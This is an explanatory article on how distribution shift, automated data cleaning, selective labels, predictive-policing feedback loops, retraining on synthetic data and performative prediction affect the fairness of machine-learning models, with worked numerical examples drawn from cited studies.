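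In an invented example of the test for a single condition, 80% of the US patients and 50% of the Colombian patients are under 50. The condition affects 10% of people under 50 and 40% of people 50 or older in both countries, so its overall prevalence is 16% in the US data and 25% in the Colombian data.

1. Split each dataset into two parts. On the first parts, train a classifier to guess the country from a patient's age and sex. Its predictions show how common each kind of patient is in each country.
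2. In the second parts, weight each patient by the inverse of how common that kind of patient is in their own country. A younger US patient gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, an older one 1/0.2, or 5, and every Colombian patient gets 2. Younger and older patients now count equally in both datasets.
3. Compare the weighted prevalences. Both are 25%, so age explains the whole difference. If the condition had affected 60% of older Colombians, the weighted figures would be 25% and 35%, and the country would have a direct effect.
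4. Repeat the comparison on many random resamples, to judge whether a remaining difference could be due to chance.

In the real data, the Colombian patients were older than the US patients (a median of 44 against 40), while the proportions of men and women were similar. After weighting, three of the 27 categories still differed significantly in prevalence. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage, was more common in Colombia. The photographs also differed between the two countries among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one type of skin growth in older women, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

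The population, the diseases and the way doctors took pictures had therefore all changed at once. None of the conditions that would guarantee a stable fairness measure held. For equalized odds, the guarantee requires photographs of people with the same condition, age and sex to look the same in both places, and the last test rejected that.

A mixed shift can occur even between units of the same hospital. In a second case, Schrouff and colleagues used records from one Boston hospital to predict which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients from the general units, then tested it on another 10% of them and on 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both tests, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general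 units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. Statistical tests showed that the patients' age and sex, their other illnesses and their treatments had all changed. They showed no significant direct change in laboratory results and vital signs or in length of stay. The reason for admission affects nearly everything in these records, but the model did not have access to it.

The researchers then corrected the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalized odds gap in those units almost to zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points. The reversal among middle-aged patients probably explains part of this, because a correction that favours a group where it does badly will widen the gap where that group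 already does well. Enforcing demographic parity in the general units did not help in the cardiac units either.

Another remedy is to drop the features whose meaning changes between sites, as Singh and colleagues did in their flu simulation. In the intensive care data, this would leave no usable features. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can run the tests before choosing a remedy.

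The tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, on random halves of the same data, and they correctly detected shifts that the researchers had created on purpose. However, they can miss a real change when the sample is small, so finding no change does not prove stability. They also need labelled cases from the new site and an assumed order of causes.

### Census data across states and years

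Hospital studies usually compare only a few places. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used the American Community Survey, a large annual US Census Bureau survey, to build datasets for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a working person earned more than $50,000. They measured demographic parity between Black and White people.

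When a model was trained in each state and tested in the other 49, accuracy and the parity gap both varied substantially, and either could go up or down. A model whose thresholds were adjusted to achieve parity in its home state could still fail to achieve it in another. One fairness method reduced the parity gap by about ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others, and threshold adjustment reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

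Time made much less difference. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year up to 2018, but their parity gap stayed almost constant, both for a model with no fairness training and for three methods of enforcing parity. Models that satisfied parity in 2014 therefore still satisfied it in 2018. Gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity also hardly changed on most of the other tasks.

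Ding and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. One possibility is that demographic parity depends only on people's features, and the national mix of ages, jobs and education changes little in four years but differs a great deal between states such as Mississippi and Massachusetts. The result may not hold over longer periods or through a sudden change such as a recession.

National parity can hide gaps within states. Suppose a model flags 40% of White people and 30% of Black people in one state, and the reverse in another state of the same size and racial make-up. Nationally it flags 35% of each group, so parity holds, even though each state has a ten-point gap. It therefore matters whether a developer enforces parity nationally or within each state.

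| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Parity gap | Accuracy, separate models for each state | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Thresholds adjusted for parity | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Separate state models were about a point more accurate, and adjusting their thresholds left almost no national gap.

Training on newer data did not make models fairer either. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the 1994 census income dataset used in many of the experiments in earlier sections and trained a model on its 49,531 records. The true positive rate (TPR) was 58.0% for White people and 46.5% for Black people. A model trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018 had TPRs of 66.5% and 51.7%. The gap widened from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, even though the newer model had over 30 times as much training data.

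The two years are hard to compare partly because the income threshold is fixed. In 1994, 76% of people earned less than $50,000, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. By 2018, about 37% of the people in the new dataset earned more than that. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold in the 1994 data, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by removing them changed substantially. So even if a label keeps the same definition for decades, the group of people it picks out can change, and so can the fairness of a model that predicts it.

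## Can cleaning the data make a model less fair?

Even if the population stays the same, an organisation can change its data by cleaning them. Some organisations collect new records and retrain their models every night, so they leave the cleaning to software that looks for values that seem wrong and replaces them. These replacements can widen the gaps between groups, sometimes while making the model more accurate.

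### The usual steps

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested three common kinds of cleaning.

| Problem | How the software finds it | How the software repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | looks for empty fields | fills in the column's mean, median or most common value, or a marker that means "missing" |
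| Outliers, values far from the rest | flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, values far outside the middle half of the column, or the 1% of records that are easiest to separate from the others | fills in the column's mean, median or most common value |
| Suspected label errors | flags labels that a model trained on the same data finds unlikely | switches the label |

Filling gaps in data can harm one group. Suppose a lender approves loans based on income alone. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, half earning $50,000 and half earning $30,000. Everyone earning $50,000 would repay a loan, and everyone earning $30,000 would default. The lender knows every income in A but is missing 40 in B, 20 at each level. The 160 recorded incomes average $40,000, so the data-cleaning software fills all 40 gaps with that figure.

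| | Group A | Group B, true incomes | Group B, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at $50,000 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Applicants at $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Applicants at $30,000 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| TPR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Half of the 40 people at $40,000 would repay. A lender that requires an 86% chance of repayment, as in the first section's example, refuses them all, including 20 people in B who would have repaid. A lender that requires only a 40% chance approves them all, which raises B's FPR from 0 to 0.40. Either way, everyone with a gap gets the same decision, and only people in B have gaps.

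Outlier rules can do more damage to a small group. Suppose 900 people in group A have incomes spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000, and 100 people in group B earn between $10,000 and $20,000. The middle half of all incomes runs from about $43,300 to $54,400. A common rule flags any value that is more than 1.5 times the width of this range below or above it, which here includes any income below about $26,700. The rule would flag everyone in B, even though their incomes are correct. If the software then replaced the flagged incomes with the overall median, the records would show everyone in B earning about $49,000.

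### What cleaning did in 26,400 models

Guha and colleagues used five public datasets: two on income from the US census (48,844 and 378,817 records), two on credit (150,000 and 1,000) and one on heart disease (70,000). They compared groups by sex, race or age. A positive prediction was always the outcome a person would want, such as a loan or priority for treatment.

For each dataset, model type and cleaning method, the researchers trained 100 models on cleaned data and 100 on uncleaned data, using the same random splits. The models were logistic regression, boosted trees and nearest neighbours, which classifies a person by the most similar records. Statistical tests showed whether accuracy and the fairness gaps had improved, worsened or not changed significantly. Most models can't handle missing values, so the uncleaned version for that problem left incomplete records out of training and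 filled in missing values only in the test data.

The table gives the counts from Guha and colleagues, with the remaining comparisons showing no significant change.

| Cleaning step | Groups defined by | Comparisons | Accuracy worse / better | Equal opportunity worse / better | Predictive parity worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | one attribute | 108 | 14 / 47 | 40 / 16 | 24 / 33 |
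| | two attributes | 54 | 4 / 27 | 12 / 15 | 3 / 28 |
| Replacing outliers | one attribute | 189 | 90 / 42 | 92 / 7 | 45 / 28 |
| | two attributes | 108 | 52 / 25 | 36 / 1 | 18 / 23 |
| Switching labels | one attribute | 21 | 5 / 13 | 1 / 17 | 10 / 7 |
| | two attributes | 12 | 3 / 8 | 0 / 12 | 8 / 4 |

For groups defined by one attribute, cleaning made fairness worse in 212 of the 636 results across the two fairness measures and better in 108. Filling gaps and switching labels were unlikely to reduce accuracy, as the paper's abstract says of cleaning in general. But replacing outliers reduced accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons, probably because the rules flagged many correct values.

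Switching suspect labels usually narrowed the gap in equal opportunity, but it widened the gap in predictive parity more often than it narrowed it. It also made demographic parity worse in more than three quarters of cases. The accepted manuscript suggests this happened because the model became more cautious and gave fewer positive predictions to disadvantaged groups. The published version instead suggests that the model became less cautious and gave undeserved positive predictions to privileged groups. The counts record only whether a gap grew or shrank, so they cannot show which explanation is right. There are also only 21 comparisons, from seven pairs of dataset and attribute with three models each.

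Filling in missing values had different effects when groups were defined by two attributes, for example when white men were compared with Black women. It now improved predictive parity far more often than it worsened it, and did the same for equal opportunity by a slight margin. Demographic parity still worsened more often than it improved (38.9% of cases against 22.2%). An auditor who compared men with women could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same cleaned data than one who compared white men with Black women. The two-attribute comparisons leave out people who are disadvantaged in only one respect, such as white women and Black men.

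Some cleaning methods did less harm than others. Guha and colleagues studied 60 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 30 at least one improved it. Only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. When categorical values were missing, replacing them with a "missing" marker improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other methods. A marker helps when the absence of a value is informative. In one of the census datasets, for example, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them. A model can learn this from a marker, but not if the blanks are filled with the most common occupation. Developers would have to measure fairness for each method to find the less harmful ones, but they usually choose the method with the highest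 accuracy.

### Filling gaps or deleting records

Since the baseline for missing values deleted incomplete records from training, the 40 cases in which equal opportunity got worse mean that filling gaps was less fair than deleting records. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, reached a similar result. They removed values from three complete datasets on credit, income and re-arrest, at a rate of 50%, in three ways:

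- completely at random
- depending on recorded information, such as a person's race
- depending on the missing value itself, as when people with little education leave the education question blank

They then deleted the incomplete records or filled in the missing values by one of three methods. Deletion gave the smallest fairness gaps on average. Filling in the most common value, or a value from the most similar records, gave the largest. The reason the values were missing made little consistent difference. In the credit data, fairer combinations tended to be less accurate, but the other two datasets showed no such trade-off.

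An earlier analysis, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), favoured filling in missing values because this offered a wider range of compromises between performance and fairness. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers test the models. Bhatti and colleagues tested theirs only on complete records, but a lender that deletes incomplete records from its training data still has to decide on applicants who leave a field blank. Deletion can also remove too many people from a small group. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) similarly warns about deleting unusual records to protect privacy, although in its experiments the amount of deletion had no consistent effect on group fairness.

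Probably no single method of filling gaps in data is best in general. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for these methods, including cases where gaps arise for several reasons at once or for different reasons in training and in use. Across 29,736 pipelines, they found no method that was best everywhere.

### Data preparation designed for fairness

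Some methods change the data in order to make a model fairer. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, compared four of them. The most successful, reweighing, leaves every record unchanged but gives some more influence in training. A record from group $s$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)},$$

the share of such records there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose 50 of 100 people in A and 25 of 100 in B have positive labels. Positive records in B then get a weight of $0.5 \times 0.375 / 0.125 = 1.5$, and those in A get 0.75. After weighting, 37.5% of each group is positive.

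In the older census dataset, the share of people with positive labels differed by 19.5 percentage points between groups, and reweighing reduced the difference to zero. At most thresholds, a logistic regression model trained on the weighted data had smaller gaps between groups in positive predictions than one trained on the unweighted data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was similar.

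A second method, Learned Fair Representations, rewrites the records to hide group membership. It also reduced the gaps, but it cut the number of positive labels in a re-arrest dataset from 2,795 to 161 and labeled all 1,000 people in a credit dataset positive. A small gap is weak evidence of fairness when the labels have changed this much.

Other researchers have adapted weighting to missing values. According to a study that Bhatti and colleagues review, this method hardly changed fairness when values were missing completely at random, and it helped most when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) credits an earlier system, Capuchin, with being the first to formally treat fairness as a database repair problem. It also points out that existing repair methods assume that the set of attributes is complete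 and that each attribute is correctly classified as allowed to influence the decision or not. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) leaves open whether developers can adapt ordinary cleaning tools to fairness constraints or will need new ones.

### Searching for the most damaging errors

These methods may work on the data researchers usually test them on but fail when errors follow a pattern. To look for such failures, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAVAGE, a program described in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. It treats the whole data pipeline as a black box and searches for the realistic errors that harm it most.

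1. The user chooses a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing records) and a budget, the largest share of records that SAVAGE may alter.
2. SAVAGE starts with patterns based on one feature, such as age. For each pattern it tries different ranges of values and different probabilities of error, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Each time, it corrupts the training data, runs the cleaning and training steps, and measures the model on unaltered test data.
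3. It keeps the most damaging patterns, adds another feature to each and tunes them again.
4. It stops when adding a feature does no further harm or the pattern reaches a maximum length.

In a dataset of 905 people in India, for example, it removed values for people who had diabetes, no family history of the disease and at most two pregnancies. The researchers measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the TPR and the share of positive predictions that are correct into a score between 0 and 1. With a 10% budget, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81, while patterns that other researchers had designed by hand reduced it only to 0.88. With a 30% budget, F1 fell to 0.36, compared with 0.87 for the hand-designed patterns.

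Random errors did far less damage than SAVAGE's, as in *Fault Lines*. On census data with an automatic cleaning tool, the worst of 100 random corruptions left a logistic regression model with an AUC of 0.85, even with a 50% budget. SAVAGE reduced the AUC to 0.58 with a 10% budget and 0.46 with a 30% budget, while random guessing scores 0.50. Wrong labels and missing records did more harm than missing values. With a 15% budget for either wrong labels or missing records, the AUC on census data fell below 0.6 with every cleaning tool tested.

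The researchers also searched for errors that would widen the equal opportunity gap on census data, with a 10% budget. Without these errors, F1 was 0.555 for ordinary training and at least 0.471 for the fairness methods. The paper doesn't report the gaps on the original data, so the table compares the methods after corruption but doesn't show how much fairness each one lost.

| Training method | F1, wrong labels | Equal opportunity gap | F1, missing records | Equal opportunity gap |
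|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Learned Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Method designed for this kind of error | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Reweighing more than doubled the gap when labels were wrong. Its weights depend on the recorded labels, so wrong labels lead to wrong weights. Methods designed for each kind of error kept the gap smaller, but with wrong labels the resulting model was too inaccurate to be useful.

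These are worst cases, and the most damaging patterns depend on the true label. Such patterns may be rare in practice, although missing data could plausibly depend on the label when, for instance, sick people skip appointments. The search also chooses patterns by their effect on the same test data used for the paper's reported results, which probably exaggerates the damage somewhat in small datasets.

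Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that missing values in real data follow patterns. In 398 public census tables, they could predict from the other columns which values were missing, with an F1 above 0.9 for 91% of the columns that had missing values. Some of these values may be missing because the question did not apply, such as a child's occupation.

### No clean version to compare with

Guha and colleagues could not check whether any repair was correct, because no verified version of their datasets exists. Checking would mean comparing each record with the person's bank or medical files, but publishers usually remove names before releasing such datasets.

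They found that missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, but suspected outliers and label errors showed no consistent pattern. Either those errors are spread evenly, or the software misses more of them in disadvantaged groups. Missing values are the only kind of error that software can detect with certainty.

It also affects the fairness results. Guha and colleagues never switched labels in the test data, so an improvement in equal opportunity means that the gap measured on the recorded labels shrank. In the earlier hospital example, wrong records gave a fair model an apparent 20-point gap. A cleaning method that closed this gap would count as an improvement even though it made the model unfair.

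When data-cleaning software switches a label, it replaces what was recorded with a model's guess. Suppose most people on low incomes default on loans, but a group of recent immigrants on low incomes usually repays. A model trained on few of these immigrants will give their "repaid" labels a low probability, and the software may change correct labels to "defaulted". A model trained on the cleaned data will then learn that these immigrants default.

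Unlike researchers with public data, an organisation that holds the original documents can check its repairs against them. A lender could compare 100 flagged incomes from each group with payslips. If 90 of the flagged values in A were wrong but only 50 in B, half of the repairs in B would replace correct incomes with invented ones. The lender would also need to check some unflagged records for errors the software had missed, as with the missed tumours in the hospital example.

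## What happens when a model is retrained on data shaped by its own decisions?

Data-cleaning software can write one model's guesses into the next model's training data. A model's decisions also affect that data even when nobody alters a record, because they determine which borrowers a bank observes and which streets the police watch. Retraining is the usual response to changing data, but in these cases it can preserve the earlier model's mistakes or make them worse.

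### Refusals that never get corrected

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call outcomes like this selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 86%, as in the first section's example. Of the applicants with short credit histories, 90% would repay, but the model estimates 80% from the lender's early data. The lender refuses them all and collects no new records about them, so the estimate stays at 80% each time the model is retrained. If instead 80% would repay and the model predicted 90%, the lender would approve these applicants, see the extra defaults and lower its estimate. Mistakes that harm applicants therefore last longer than those that harm the lender.

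An audit of the lender's own records cannot reveal a gap in true positive rates (TPRs) between groups, because the lender knows the outcome only for people it approved. Suppose 100 people in each of groups A and B would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in A and 50 in B. The TPRs are 0.90 and 0.50, but the TPR measured from the records is 1 in both groups, because everyone recorded as repaying was approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero.

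Real lending data show some of this selection. In the consumer loan data that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examines, people from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults to test their methods. Even a complete list of applicants may reflect selection, because people may choose where to apply according to their chances of success, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes.

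One remedy is to lend to some people at random. If the lender gives each of 400 applicants with short histories a 5% chance of approval, it will gain about 20 records, each representing 20 applicants. If a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns and 80% of these people repay, the 20 loans together will lose about as much as eight good loans earn. The estimated repayment rate will also be rough. If the true rate is 90%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 77% to 100%.

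Valdrighi and colleagues add a second model, which predicts whether each refused person would have repaid. Errors in these predictions most distort the estimated repayment rate of the group that the lender refuses most often. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of B and 20% of A, and the second model underestimates repayment among refused people by 10 points in both groups. The estimated share of people who would repay is then 6 points too low in B and 2 points too low in A, so the measured gap between the groups is off by 4 points. To limit this error, their method discourages lending rules that separate accepted and refused people too sharply, because the lender can check the predictions only on people it has accepted.

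Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method in a simulation in which credit scores rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. Four existing methods, three of which can enforce fairness constraints, had equal opportunity gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 because they measured fairness only on accepted people. The new method reduced the gap to 0.03, but the lender made less money. The lender's balance grew from 1,000 to 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the other methods. The theory requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan, but a version that refused the least promising applicants outright still had a gap of only 0.05.

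### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. Some of these records come from residents' reports and others from officers, who discover incidents only in the places they patrol.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering an incident. The police start with 60 recorded incidents in North and 40 in South, and they make 1,000 patrols a month. If they divide patrols in proportion to the records, 600 go to North and find about 60 incidents, and 400 go to South and find about 40. The records now show about 120 and 80, so the split is still 60:40, and on average it stays there. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, North gains about 100 records every month, and no further crime in South is recorded.

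Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the proportional rule as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour is the district. The police draw a ball to choose where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they discover an incident. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its probabilities depend only on the starting records. If North starts with 60 records and South with 40, North's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. If they start with 6 and 4, there is about a one in four chance that South ends up with more patrols than North. In both cases, the police cannot learn from the data that the districts have equal crime.

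Even the proportional rule creates a runaway feedback loop when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in North and 11% in South, South eventually gets all the patrols. This can take a very long time if the police keep all their old records, because South's records must grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of North's records to South's. Discarding old records speeds up the process. In simulations with estimated drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods, where 1% of records expired each day, one neighbourhood had all the patrols within 1,000 days, though its share of the crime justified only 56.7% of them.

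Residents' reports reduce the error because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives that neighbourhood a long-run share of about 60%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

Their correction is to discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. With a 60:40 split, the police would discard 60% of the discoveries in North and 40% of those in South. They would keep 24 of North's 60 and 24 of South's 40, so the new records would show equal crime. If South's discovery rate were 11%, they would keep about 26 there, which matches the true ratio. The table shows average results for the two districts with equal crime.

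| How the police assign patrols | Records after 1 month, North and South | After 12 months | North's share after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 120 and 80 | 780 and 520 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 1,260 and 40 | 97% |
| In proportion, with the correction | 84 and 64 | 358 and 338 | 51% |

The police can apply this filter without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations with PredPol, a commercial program. The predictions varied widely between runs without the filter but stayed near the true ratio, though with a lot of noise, when it was applied.

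The correction needs some patrols in both districts, because if every patrol goes to North, the records contain no new information about South. It also assumes that officers are equally good at discovering crime everywhere. If the two districts had equal crime, but patrols discovered it 20% of the time in North and 10% of the time in South, the corrected records would send two thirds of the patrols to North.

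### Models that learn from other models' output

Language and image models now train partly on synthetic data produced by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain why rare cases disappear first. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a certain kind of person, and a perfect model generates 1,000 new records. There is a 37% chance that none of them describes such a person, in which case a model trained only on the new records will never generate such a record.

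This process resembles the urn. A group's share does not change on average, but in each run it drifts at random until one kind of record has replaced all the others. A group with a 10% share has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing. This would take a very long time in large datasets, since with 10,000 records one round typically moves a 10% share by only about 0.3 percentage points. Faster damage must come from errors in the models.

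One such error is exaggeration. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women and a model always gives the most likely answer, it will describe every nurse as a woman. If it instead gives each answer as often as it occurs in the data, the share will remain about 80%. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

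Shumailov and colleagues trained successive versions of a small language model, each on text written by the one before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, started at about 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the model got only slightly worse. They argue that rare cases often matter for marginalized groups, but they did not measure the effect on any group.

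In one experiment in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a chain of 40 classifiers to recognise images of coloured digits, with each classifier learning from its predecessor's labels. Colour was the protected attribute. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15%, and on one dataset the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds both grew by about 0.2. An auditor who used the predecessors' labels would have missed the damage, because the classifiers looked nearly 100% accurate against those labels and had almost no equalized odds gap.

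In another experiment, each image generator also learned from its predecessor's images. With celebrity photographs, the share of the underrepresented gender fell to 0% within ten generations. This was an extreme case, because the first generator already misrepresented the photographs and the classifiers started with near-chance accuracy. With a dataset of faces balanced by race and gender, the images deteriorated but the groups' shares stayed stable.

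The decline was considerably slower when real images made up half of the training data. Wyllie and colleagues also selected training batches with equal numbers from each combination of group and label, as far as the available images allowed. This usually made the digit and celebrity classifiers fairer. It did not help with the balanced faces, because the first generator produced too few usable images of most races. In all these chains, each model's synthetic data came only from the model immediately before it, which the researchers describe as a worst case.

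A more recent experiment suggests that unfairness can grow early. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies, split evenly among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model then rewrote every biography from its first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and was trained on the results. The researchers had the model identify people's professions and averaged the squared gap in TPR between men and women across professions.

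| Stage | Gender gap score | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on biographies | 10.3 | 44.4% |
| After real biographies | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| After 1 round on its own text | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 19.4 | 32.1% |

The gap grew in the first round while general knowledge hardly changed. Existing associations became stronger, so the model recognised female nurses and male professors more reliably than their colleagues of the other sex. The paper also reports that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this is weak evidence that the model still worked well. The researchers calculated perplexity on each round's training data, so the improvement shows only that the model became better at predicting its own text.

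The gap grew more slowly and less steadily when each round restarted from the same model. With another way of prompting for biographies, it rose to 18.8, then fell to 13.5 as the model became less accurate. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset.

The amount of real data needed to keep a gap from growing indefinitely depends on how strongly the model exaggerates it. Suppose each model enlarges the gap in its training data by a fifth. With no real data, the gap would be about 2.5 times as large after five rounds. If half of each round's data were real, it would level off at 1.25 times the original. If only a tenth were real, it would keep growing. Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which enough human data prevented or reduced collapse. However, their own synthetic biographies each began with a real opening, so nearly half of the text was human-written, and the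 gap still grew.

Real data also contain the original bias, and they can change. Wyllie and colleagues modelled a population in which people stop using a system that serves them badly, so newly collected data include fewer of these people even though every record is genuine.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A refused loan hides an outcome, but a prediction can also change one. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is at a stable point if it is the best model for the data it produces itself:

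$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_{S})}\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)).$$

Retraining a stable model on the data its decisions produce returns the same model. The lender that refuses everyone with a short credit history has a stable model if $D(\theta)$ contains only the loans it has made.

The paper's biased coin example also applies to loans. Suppose half of a bank's customers are riskier than the others. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier half and 30% of the safer half would default. A higher predicted risk raises a customer's interest rate, so the actual risk rises or falls by a quarter of a percentage point for each point the prediction rises or falls.

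| Round | Predicted default, riskier half | Actual default, riskier half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 76.3% |
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The predictions for the safer half settle at 23.3%. Once the model is stable, its predictions match the outcomes exactly, so a check of predicted against actual defaults would show no error. But the difference between the two halves has grown from 40 to 53 points. If the riskier half were group B and the safer half group A, the model would have widened the gap in default rates between the groups, and its predictions would match the wider gap.

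A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. If the bank predicted 90% for the riskier half and 10% for the safer half, 80% and 20% would default. The predictions would be ten percentage points off, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The bank would reduce its error by driving more people into default, so minimizing error on the data a model produces is not a safe goal for the people it affects.

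Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions, which involve three numbers.

- Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- Strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so that each dataset has one clear best model.
- Smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

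Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the loan example, each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails, and the loss of a neural network is usually not convex. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, which rules out outside changes such as a recession.

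When retraining doesn't converge, the model's predictions can swing back and forth. A navigation app that predicts a traffic jam on the motorway will send drivers to a side road. Retrained on that day's traffic, it will predict a jam on the side road and send them back. Training on both days together would dampen the swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge to a stable point faster and in a broader class of problems.

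Under somewhat different conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable points lie close to the model with the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces. The distance depends on how strongly predictions affect the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the model with the highest such error. Retraining reliably converges to that point when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

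### Fairness constraints that lower a group's credit scores

Fairness constraints also change the people they affect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to a disadvantaged group's average credit score after one round of lending. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so the change in the group's average is

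$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ the probability that the bank lends to them, and $\Delta(x)$ the expected change in a borrower's score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 75% chance of repaying, but the bank needs a borrower to have an 86% chance to make money. Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have an 80% chance and 800 have a 50% chance. A loan would change the scores of these three sets of people by an average of +30, +10 and −50 points, respectively. In group A, 40% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance.

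| Bank's rule | Size of group A | Loans in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | any | 100 | +3 |
| Demographic parity | 10,000 | 400 | −6 |
| Demographic parity | 5,000 | 200 | +4 |
| Equal opportunity | 10,000 | 200 | +4 |

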